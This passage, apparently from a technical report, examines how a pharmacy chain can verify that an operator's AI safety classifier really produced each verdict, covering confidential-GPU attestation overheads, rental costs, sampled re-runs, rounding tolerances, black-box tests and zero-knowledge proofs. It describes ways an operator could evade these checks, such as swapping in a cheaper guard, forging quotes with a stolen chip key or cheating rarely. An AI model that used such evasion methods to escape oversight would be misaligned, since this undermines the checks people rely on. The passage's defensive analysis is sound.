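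Replacing the verdict key every day would limit the damage from a stolen key, provided the intruder no longer has access when the key changes. The StackWarp attack, for example, can recover a private key from one faulty signature. Changing the key daily does nothing against someone who holds the processor's certification key, because that person can produce a valid quote for a new verdict key every day.

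## Latency, throughput and price

Changing the verdict key every day adds little overhead, because each change needs only one more quote, which takes about a second. Other parts of the proof add more overhead, some only when the guard starts and others with every verdict.

### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the delays on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Both work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing and so has an interest in reporting low overhead. But the comparison is fair, because they ran each workload twice on the same server and changed only whether TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode were on.

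Encrypting everything that passes between the processor and the GPU is one source of delay. A single processor core does this work for each GPU, and adding threads doesn't help, so the rate is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second. In another test, the rate was 3.5 gigabytes per second with encryption and 51.6 without. At the slower rate, a safety classifier's 16 gigabytes of weights would take 4.6 seconds to reach the GPU instead of 0.3. The weights then stay on the GPU. A conversation of 2,000 tokens takes up roughly 8 kilobytes, and encrypting a transfer that small takes a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds.

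The commands matter more. A model's calculation consists of many small steps, and the processor sends the GPU a command for each. In confidential mode a command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, or about 12 more. Asad and Grunseid turn this into a rule for the extra time per pass through the model, where $n$ is the number of commands:

$$t_{\text{extra}} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

The test program imitated a model with 36 layers and sent about 181 commands per pass. At 12 microseconds per command, the rule predicts a difference of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured difference was 3.7 milliseconds, which suggests that the rule gives a minimum. The paper also describes 12 microseconds as a floor, because the delay per command rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential machine.

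Software can avoid most of this extra time with a CUDA graph, a recording of many commands that the processor can start with a single command. When the test program recorded the whole pass, the extra time fell from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09. Real serving software usually records only parts of the pass. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, splits its recording at every attention layer. With a 9-billion-parameter model, vLLM still sent about 185 commands per pass, and confidential mode reduced its speed by a third.

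Models too large for one GPU also incur overhead from encrypted links between GPUs. On the B200, this encryption reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long. An 8-billion-parameter guard model fits on one GPU and avoids this overhead.

Asad and Grunseid did not time start-up or attestation, which involve hashing the weights and producing quotes, so those figures come from other studies. They found that confidential mode reserves just 700 megabytes of the B200's 183 gigabytes of memory and does not increase power use. A GPU in confidential mode sometimes draws less power, but only because it spends more time waiting.

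### Why chatbot averages mislead

These GPU benchmarks all timed chat models rather than safety classifiers, and the two kinds of model differ in how their running time is divided.

A language model reads the whole prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass for each. The time to first token covers any wait in the queue, the reading pass and the first output token. A guard that takes its score from a single pass, such as Shieldstral, is then finished. One that writes "safe" and a category needs only a few more passes. Benchmarks usually report tokens per second over answers of several hundred tokens, so the reading pass hardly affects the result.

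Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight GPUs, using prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 requests at a time. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% when the answers had 256 tokens and by 1.1% when they had 2,048. The 1.1% comes from a single run and is probably too low, since two sets of five repeated runs gave 2.8% and 3.6%.

Asad and Grunseid's throughput figures imply that, leaving out one low run, confidential mode added 0.7 to 1.0 seconds to each request, whether the output was 256 tokens or 2,048. This slows a 5-second request proportionally much more than a 25-second one. They attribute most of the delay to the encrypted exchange between GPUs while the model processed the prompt. A safety classifier on one GPU has no such exchange, but any other fixed delay per request would still slow a one-word verdict proportionally more than a long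 response.

The single-GPU results follow the same pattern. Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model, lost 2% to 3% of its throughput, and its time to first token rose 2% to 10%. With 32 requests at a time and the fullest use of recorded commands, the first token arrived after 689 milliseconds instead of 625.

NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on its newer B300 GPUs, in tests of a 397-billion-parameter model that wrote 1,024 tokens per answer. It lists time to first token, which would be the most useful number for a guard, among the metrics it collected, but its results table has only throughput and time per output token. NVIDIA explains that the overhead of submitting work affects small units of work more, and a verdict on a short reply is a small unit.

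### Patched and unpatched software

The software that serves the model can matter more than the hardware. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, a chat model the same size as the pharmacy chain's guard, on an unmodified copy of SGLang, another common serving program. Confidential mode cut its throughput by 34% to 39%. With 64 concurrent requests, the time to first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds.

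In confidential mode, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% because of a small copy. After each token, the software copies the result from the GPU to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks everything else, so the GPU has to wait for it to finish.

A patch moves the copy to a separate thread so the GPU can continue. On a patched server with one GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of less than 1% at every load from 1 to 32 requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

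But they tested the patched server with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B. It has nine times as many parameters as the guard, so each pass takes longer and a fixed delay is a smaller share of it. They don't report time to first token for this server either. A loss of under 1% is therefore plausible for an 8-billion-parameter guard, but nobody has measured one on the patched server.

The unpatched figures may also overstate the slowdown for a guard. A guard that computes its score in one pass copies one result per verdict, whereas a chat model copies hundreds per answer. Some of the extra 150 milliseconds before the first token may have come from waiting behind other requests that were still generating tokens, and a server that only gives verdicts would have few such requests. Guards that give a new score after every token, such as HaloGuard 2.0, and monitors that reason at length before answering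 would still incur the copying delay at each token.

### Older GPUs

The closest match to the pharmacy case is a test by Schambach and colleagues, who ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, the H100's successor, with one request at a time. Confidential mode raised the time to first token by up to 38% for short prompts and by 11% for prompts of 1,024 tokens. The increase for a guard that reads a whole conversation would be nearer 11%.

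Their throughput overhead of 35% to 63% looks much worse, but they probably divided the difference by the slower rate. The time between tokens rose by similar percentages, 35% to 74%, whereas a 63% fall in throughput would have made each token take nearly three times as long. Measured against the faster rate, as Asad and Grunseid do, the loss would be about 26% to 39%, close to the result for unpatched software on the B200.

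In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report throughput gaps of 11.5% to 21.1% for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a rented Google server. They explicitly divide the difference by the slower rate, so these gaps correspond to losses of about 10% to 17%. The larger model reached its limit earlier, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They advise operators to plan for 15% to 25% more capacity and then test with their own traffic.

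Wang and colleagues' headline figures for time to first token, increases of 22% and 28% in confidential mode, are of little use for a guard. They sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, though in their other test the server could finish only about 1.5 per second. The average wait for the first token was 280 seconds in ordinary mode and 341 in confidential mode, according to the units they give, and nearly all of that must be time in the queue. When they instead kept the number of requests fixed, Mistral-7B's first token came anywhere from 23% sooner to 6% later in confidential mode.

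*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller losses. Working at ETH Zurich with some support from Intel, the team ran Llama2-7B on rented H100s and lost 4% to 8% of throughput, less with larger batches and longer prompts. They used vLLM, the same program that lost a third of its speed on the B200. The two tests used different GPUs, processors, models and versions of vLLM, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

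| Study | GPU and model | Loss of throughput | Increase in time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified SGLang | B200, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | 58% with 64 requests |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched SGLang | B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in the main test | Not reported |
| Asad and Grunseid, no overlap to lose | B200, Nemotron 120B | 2–3% | 2–10% |
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% | Not published |
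| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama-3.1-8B | About 26–39%, converted | 11–38% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | About 10–17%, converted | Mostly queueing |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama2-7B | 4–8% | Not reported |

For a guard that reads about 1,000 tokens on a well-configured server, a reasonable guess is that latency increases by around 10%, based on results for Nemotron and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which is a guard. On unpatched software the increase could be 50% or more. The pharmacy chain's operator can measure the increase in an afternoon by timing its own guard in both modes on real conversations. It should restart the machine between runs, because Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that fell to 2% after a clean start.

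### Running the guard without a GPU

An operator can also run a guard in a TEE on a CPU, without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama2 models this way on recent Intel servers, whose CPUs have circuits for the matrix arithmetic in language models. On a single CPU, TDX reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's throughput by 6% to 11% and SGX by 5% to 6%. When the model was spread over two CPUs, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24% and SGX's reached 230%.

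They also found that, for small batches of short prompts, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. Their prices were equal at a batch size of 128. With longer prompts, the GPU became cheaper at much smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% price advantage for the processor into a 10% disadvantage.

A guard reads long prompts, so a GPU is the better choice on price per token. But that price assumes a busy machine. If a guard is idle most of the day, the hourly rent matters more, and a CPU is cheaper to rent. Before renting one, an operator would have to check that verdicts arrive quickly enough, because Chrapek and colleagues measured latency as the time per generated token, not the time to read a long prompt.

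### The one timing with a real guard

Jin and colleagues found that a call to Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds on average in their system, compared with 421 in an ordinary deployment. They attribute the extra time to encryption and to the network proxies that carry traffic in and out of the enclave. The guard itself ran on an outside company's servers in both cases, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of running a guard inside a TEE.

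The call times also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 200 milliseconds, so the 30% increase is only approximate. The agent's reply, which also came from an outside model, took 2.8 seconds with the enclave and 2.1 without it. One guard call and one reply took about 3.5 seconds with the enclave, including 98 milliseconds for an attestation, and about 2.5 seconds without it. Verifying the attestation took a user another 5 milliseconds.

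Jin and colleagues consider the added latency acceptable for a chatbot. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row, with a guard call before each, an extra 126 milliseconds per call would add about 13 seconds per hundred actions.

### Hashing once and signing often

The largest delay in any of these systems comes from hashing the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues took 43.3 seconds to produce a proof for a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B on a confidential H100, compared with 14.5 seconds in the same confidential machine without their measurements. Hashing accounted for 27.2 seconds of the added time and the hardware's evidence for about 0.75. They report the overhead as 66% because they divide the added time by the total, but the job took almost three times as long as it did without the measurements.

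The same setup needed only 11% of its total time for the proof when a session had 50 prompts, because it hashed the model once for all of them. Spread over more verdicts, the cost nearly disappears. If hashing takes 27.2 seconds and the guard gives $N$ verdicts before it restarts, each verdict's share is

$$t_{\text{hash}} = \frac{27.2\ \text{s}}{N}$$

Hashing takes 27 seconds each time the classifier starts, but customers don't wait for it because it finishes before the first verdict. Averaged over a million verdicts, it takes 27 microseconds per verdict. For a classifier that restarts every day and gives 1,000 verdicts between restarts, the average is 27 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice even if it were added to each request.

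In one of their other tests with Llama-3.1-8B, Chantasantitam and colleagues spent only about 10 seconds on all the hashing, including the model. They don't explain why this was faster.

Start-up time matters when traffic rises suddenly and the operator needs a second machine. Hashing, the slower transfer of weights and the first quote would together delay the new guard's first verdict by roughly half a minute. An operator that expects such peaks can pay to keep a spare machine ready.

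Quotes are more expensive than hashing if the operator wants one for each verdict.

| Evidence | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro attestation, Jin and colleagues | 98 ms | Producing the document |
| TDX and H100, Chantasantitam and colleagues | About 750 ms | Producing the evidence from both chips |
| TDX and H200, Schambach and colleagues | 1,161 ms | Producing the evidence and having a verifier on the same server check it |
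| Software signature, Schambach and colleagues | 15 ms | Measuring a tiny program, signing the result and having a service check it |

The last row is the closest published figure for an ordinary signature with an attested key, but it includes several other steps. The signature alone normally takes well under a millisecond. Schambach and colleagues report an average of 14.7 milliseconds over 100 timings, with a standard deviation of 151 milliseconds. One of these two numbers is probably a misprint, because 100 timings with that average cannot have a standard deviation that large.

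Generating a TDX quote for each verdict would at least triple the wait for a guard that answers in about a quarter of a second. If the software generated quotes one at a time, it could also produce at most 1.3 verdicts per second. An attested key avoids both problems. The operator could also send the reply first and the quote later, which works for an audit but not for a customer's app that displays only proven replies.

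### What the machines cost

Jin and colleagues report that their enclave cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary deployment, at $0.192 per hour compared with $0.0104. The ordinary deployment used a t3.micro, one of the smallest servers AWS rents, while the enclave needed an m5.xlarge to fit the operating system, the guardrail code and all their libraries in memory. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much an enclave would add to the bill of an operator that already rents an m5.xlarge. The difference between the two deployments is about $131 per month, which is small next to the price of a GPU.

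A confidential GPU can cost no more to rent than an ordinary one. In Azure's East US 2 region, price lists from spring 2026 show $6.98 per hour for both the confidential H100 machine (CloudPrice, *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*) and the ordinary one (CloudPrice, *Standard NC40ads H100 v5*). In Central US, the confidential machine costs $7.89 per hour, or $5.92 with a one-year commitment (Cloud Mercato, *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure*).

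Confidential computing adds about 0.6% to the price of renting a machine with one H100 from Google Cloud. Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* listed the machine at $10.92 per hour in April 2026. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.00255 per hour for each of the machine's 26 virtual processors, or about 7 cents per hour in total. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists only three zones where customers can rent this machine type in confidential form.

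The main extra cost of using a TEE comes from the lack of small confidential machines. The guard's weights take up 16 gigabytes, but the only confidential machine Microsoft's *nccadsh100v5 series* lists has a 94-gigabyte GPU. Without a TEE, an operator could use an older, cheaper GPU or rent part of a large one, but Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode supported neither option. NVIDIA has since extended the mode to the RTX PRO 6000, a card for workstations and servers, which may in time give operators a cheaper choice.

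### A million verdicts for the pharmacy chain

The cost per verdict depends on how quickly one GPU can give verdicts. No benchmark has measured this for a guard on a confidential GPU. The best substitute is Chantasantitam and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, run on a confidential H100. Reading a question and picking an answer is similar work to reading a reply and picking "safe" or "unsafe".

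Their numbers don't quite agree. The run covered 28,100 records in 7.7 minutes, or 16.5 milliseconds each, but another of their results puts the computing time at 40.5 milliseconds per record. Using both gives a range. If $t$ is the time per verdict in seconds and $p$ the hourly rent, then

$$\text{cost per million verdicts} = \frac{10^6 \times t}{3600} \times p$$

A million verdicts would keep a machine fully busy for between 4.6 and 11.3 hours and cost between $32 and $79 at $6.98 per hour. On Google's machine, they would cost between $50 and $124. A conversation with a pharmacy customer may be much longer than an exam question, and the cost rises at least in proportion to the length.

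A single client won't keep the machine fully busy. If the pharmacy chain's assistant sent a million replies per month, or one every 2.6 seconds on average, the GPU would be idle at least 98% of the time. The operator would still have to pay for it around the clock, because a customer may ask a question at any hour.

| Arrangement | Machine time | Cost per million verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine fully busy, one attested key | 4.6–11.3 hours | $32–79 |
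| Machine fully busy, GPU waits for a quote with every verdict | 213–220 hours | About $1,500 |
| One client with a million replies per month, machine always on | 720 hours | About $5,000 |

The figures in all three rows are extrapolated from a chat model, but the third hardly depends on the guard's speed. Even if conversations were ten times as long as the exam questions, one GPU could probably handle the load, so the cost would stay the same. At that volume, each verdict costs about half a cent.

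Idle time therefore adds far more to the bill than encryption does. If the operator ran unpatched software and lost 39% of its throughput, the loss would account for $12 to $31 of the cost per million verdicts on a busy machine and nothing on a mostly idle one. The operator would save much more by sharing the guard among many clients. With ten clients of the same size, the cost would fall to about $500 per million verdicts, and the GPU would still have spare capacity.

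Sharing doesn't weaken the proof, because each verdict commits to its own text and policy. But the clients have to agree on when to update the software image, since they all depend on the same measurement. For a chain that uses two verdicts on each reply, adding a second machine from another chip vendor would roughly double the bill.

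## Other ways to check which model ran

The pharmacy chain already has the replies, and anyone can download its guard, so the chain can check verdicts on its own computer without the operator needing special hardware. It could also test the service from outside, ask the operator for mathematical proofs, or have another company run the guard.

### Re-running a sample of verdicts

Suppose the operator delivers a million verdicts for October, each with its score. The chain picks 300 at random, runs the published guard on those conversations with the agreed policy and threshold, and compares the results. If a share $p$ of all verdicts is false and the chain re-runs $k$ of them, its chance of catching at least one is

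$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If 1% of the verdicts are false, 300 re-runs catch at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the same formula to check what a data centre has computed. He points out that the total hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 300 re-runs would work equally well for ten million verdicts.

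Rare cheating is harder to catch. If 0.1% of the verdicts are false, 300 re-runs have only a 26% chance of finding one, and the chain needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. It would almost certainly miss a single false verdict among a million, though it can always re-run the verdict on a reply that a customer complains about.

A verdict is false here only if the published guard would have given a different one. A smaller guard and the larger one would both label most pharmacy replies "safe", so detecting a swap by comparing labels would take many replies. Comparing scores would take far fewer, because two different models rarely give the same text the same score.

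The operator must hand over all its verdicts before it learns which ones the chain will check. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) showed how an operator could otherwise cheat in their own system, which proves randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. A cheat who could work out the sample in advance falsified one part, checked whether the sample included it, and tried again if it did, taking 12.5 milliseconds per attempt.

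At the speeds used in the earlier cost estimates, 300 re-runs take 5 to 12 seconds of GPU time. Re-running all one million would cost less than $80, because the chain can rent a machine for one night instead of the whole month. A chain with a small open guard model may therefore not need to sample, unless its conversations are very long.

When the chain re-runs the guard itself, it has to trust only its own computer. A match shows that the verdict is right, but it doesn't show when the operator computed it. The operator could send replies to customers all day without review and run the guard on them overnight. Re-running also requires the weights, so if the guard is secret, an auditor who has them would have to do it.

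### Rounding differences between honest machines

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic, therefore warns that an auditor may fail to get a bit-for-bit match even for a correct computation.

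Rounding differences affect long answers most, because one different word can change the words after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. A guard that gives a single score has no later words to change, so rounding affects its verdict only when the score is near the threshold.

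Even rare label differences between machines running the same model complicate checks by sampling. If two such machines disagree on 0.1% of labels, 26% of 300-label samples will contain at least one mismatch without any cheating. The chain therefore needs a rule for how large a difference to accept.

Karvonen and colleagues base such a rule on how strongly the checker's own copy of the model disagrees. Both sides use the same random seed, so sampling adds no differences of its own. The checker feeds the provider's whole answer through its copy in one pass. For each possible token $i$, it adds the seeded noise $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's raw number $\ell_i$. It then subtracts the total for the provider's token $t^*$ from the total for the token $\hat{t}$ that it would have chosen itself:

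$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the guard always picks the most probable token, $T$ is zero and no seed is needed. Suppose the operator reports "no", but the chain's copy scores "yes" at 2.00 and "no" at 1.99. Rounding could explain a difference of 0.01. If the scores are 4 and 1 instead, the difference is 3, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues averaged these differences over 300 tokens and could detect a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. All these tokens came from chat answers, and a guard's one-word verdicts would probably provide less evidence per token because a guard is confident about most texts.

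The operator can also supply more evidence by saving a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. With these fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. An operator that swapped in a guard that needs less compute would still have to run the real one to produce a matching fingerprint, so the swap would save no compute.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier fingerprint that takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and reports detecting changes of model, prompt and precision with no errors. Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization, but a separate detector they trained on the same fingerprints found 4-bit weights within a few tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on many strangers' computers, combined TOPLOC with random checks, rewards for valid work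 and penalties for invalid work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, but it would not have this speed advantage for a guard that already works in a single pass.

Any tolerance for differences between results gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat, and Cankaya argues that such tolerance is often unnecessary. He got bit-for-bit identical results on ordinary serving software when he fixed the GPU type, the software versions, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests in one pass). The exceptions were some models with integer weights, because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order. To use this method, the pharmacy chain would only need to add the batch size to each signed verdict, since the other settings rarely change.

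Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU types on an ordinary processor and tested it on a 4-billion-parameter model. By his estimates, the chain could check 300 verdicts by an 8-billion-parameter guard on 1,000-token conversations in roughly 50 minutes, using one large server processor and no GPU.

### Testing the service from outside

If the chain has no copy of the weights, it can send the service chosen inputs and judge the model by its answers. Cai and colleagues tried several such tests on chat models, and most failed to detect quantized copies:

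- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier research had reached about 98% on entirely different models.
- When asked who they were, models named their family or developer but gave correct technical details less than 5% of the time. An instruction to claim another identity often worked.
- Scores on standard exams barely moved. Llama-3-8B got 62.8% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy got 62.3%.
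- A statistical comparison of many answers detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but not when the provider used the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests.

Exact comparison was too strict. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to various commercial services and to their own copies of two models. The answers never matched completely, so an auditor who required identical text would have accused every provider of running a different model.

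Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. But these varied with the hardware and software, particularly in the first few tokens, and a guard's verdict may be only one token long. Providers can also stop publishing log probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that TEEs offer the most robust protection against model substitution in software. They consider adoption the main obstacle, because providers need the right hardware and have to offer attestation, and outsiders need open software and a way to verify the hashes of the weights.

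Newer tests address some of these weaknesses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and also estimates what share of requests a service diverts to another model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, because a model asked for a "random" number picks certain numbers consistently more often than others. This method wouldn't work on a guard that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

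These tests are poorly suited to the pharmacy case. The chain receives verdicts on the assistant's replies but may have no way to submit its own texts. If the guard is open, re-running real verdicts gives better evidence with less effort. If the guard is secret, the chain needs reference answers from the developer. Without them, it can show only that the service's behaviour has changed since last month.

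### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove which model gave a verdict without using special hardware or revealing the weights. As with the private reward models described earlier, the operator publishes a commitment to the weights, and every proof has to match it. For each verdict, the operator proves that the hidden model $M$, given the query $q$, produces the output $o$, which *Confidential Guardian* (2025) writes as $M(q) = o$.

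Checking a result can take much less work than computing it, as a simpler test for matrix multiplication shows. Suppose the operator claims that $WX = Y$ for matrices $W$ and $X$. The chain picks a random row of numbers $r$ and compares $rY$ with $(rW)X$, which takes far less work than multiplying the two matrices. A wrong $Y$ will almost always fail. The chain must have $W$ to run this test, whereas zero-knowledge systems make similar random checks on values that stay hidden.

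Producing the proof takes much longer than verifying it. For one run of Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce the proof with zkLLM, a 2024 system, and about 2.4 seconds to verify it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B with the zkPyTorch system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how someone trained a model, reports 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

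The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on a 13-billion-parameter one. At those rates, proving an 8-billion-parameter guard's verdict on 1,000 tokens would take 4 to 6 seconds instead of 4 minutes. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. It lists a competing system, FlashProve, that does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per parameter per token, or about 4.5 seconds for the same verdict. This conversion is rough because FlashProve's model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

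A customer would notice a delay of 4.5 seconds on every reply, and a million such proofs would keep a GPU busy for 1,250 hours, or about 52 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, but its security depends on an assumption about how models behave rather than on established cryptography. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

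Lim and Yong save time by proving only part of each computation. They divided TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, into 47 parts. Proving all of them took 1,256 seconds on ordinary processors, and proving seven took 277 seconds. With Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 parts in 1,259 seconds. If exactly one of the parts that could be sampled were false, that proof would have had a 1.9% chance of including it.

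Their proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. This version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. A guard converted this way might give different verdicts, so the operator would have to use the converted guard in daily service and test its accuracy separately. Verification on the chain doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker, but it may depend on trusting whoever generated the system's cryptographic parameters. Lim and Yong generated their own parameters for the experiment and warn that whoever does this may learn a secret that undermines the proofs.

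### Having someone else run the guard

The chain and the operator could agree on an independent company to run the guard. The operator would send it each conversation, and the company would sign the verdict and send a copy straight to the chain. This works with ordinary hardware and with secret weights, especially if the guard's developer is the host. However, it requires a machine that is always available, adds some network delay, and lets one more company read customers' questions about their medicines.

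Jin and colleagues reject a trusted auditor for their setting, where agents operate across many platforms and no single auditor has everyone's trust, but two companies with a contract can name one. The chain should choose and pay the host, because a host that depends on the operator for business has a reason to please the operator.

An independent host's signature proves only that the host issued the verdict. The host has little interest in which replies pass, but it can still save money by using a cheaper model, or make mistakes. According to *One Token Is Enough*, earlier researchers found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it.

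The chain could also run the guard itself before its website displays a reply. It would then need no proof from anyone, but a regulator would have to trust the chain's verdicts or re-run the guard to check them.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom the chain has to trust | Main cost | Secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard in a TEE | This guard gave this verdict on this text | The chip maker, the software image and whoever has physical access | A confidential machine | Yes, if an auditor identifies the hash |
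| Re-running | The published guard gives the same verdict | Its own computer | Seconds of GPU time per 300 verdicts | Only if an auditor has the weights |
| Outside tests | The answers resemble the named model's | Its reference answers | Many test queries | Only with reference answers from the developer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this verdict | The cryptography and sometimes whoever set it up | Seconds to minutes of GPU time per verdict | Yes, if an auditor identifies the commitment |
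| Independent host | The host issued this verdict | The host | An always-available machine | Yes, if the host may hold them |

### Signed verdicts with random re-runs

For an open guard, the most useful combination is a signed verdict from a TEE plus random re-runs by the chain. The signature fixes the text, the settings and the score before the chain draws its sample, so the operator can't later claim it reported something else. The re-runs don't depend on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, so they still work if the operator has forged its quotes with a stolen chip key.

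| Failure | Signed verdicts from a TEE | Random re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator uses another guard for many requests | Detect it | Detect it |
| The operator falsifies one verdict in a million | Detect it | Almost certainly miss it, unless a complaint points to the reply |
| The operator reviews replies only after sending them | Prevent it, if a gate in the TEE controls release | Miss it |
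| The operator forges quotes with a stolen chip key | Miss it | Detect it if false verdicts are common enough |
| A bug in the measured software reports the wrong label | Miss it | Detect it if the bug is common enough |
| The genuine guard passes a harmful reply | Miss it | Miss it |

An operator with a stolen key can still avoid detection by cheating rarely. If it falsifies 100 of every million verdicts, 300 re-runs a month have a 3% chance of finding a false one in a given month and a 30% chance over a year. The chain can remove most of this risk by re-running everything, or by drawing some of its sample from complaints and from replies about dangerous medicines.

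If the guard is secret, an auditor who holds the weights can do the re-runs. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace these re-runs. The operator would prove only the verdicts that the chain selects. At 4.5 seconds each, 300 proofs would take about 23 minutes. The TEE would still provide immediate evidence for every reply, while the proofs would test a sample without relying on the chip. The chain would have to allow for differences between the guard's normal arithmetic and the arithmetic that the proof covers.

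An independent host can also run the guard in a TEE. Attestation then exposes any model swap by the host, and the operator has no physical access to the chip. If the operator and the host colluded to forge attestation quotes, the chain's own re-runs could still reveal the false verdicts.
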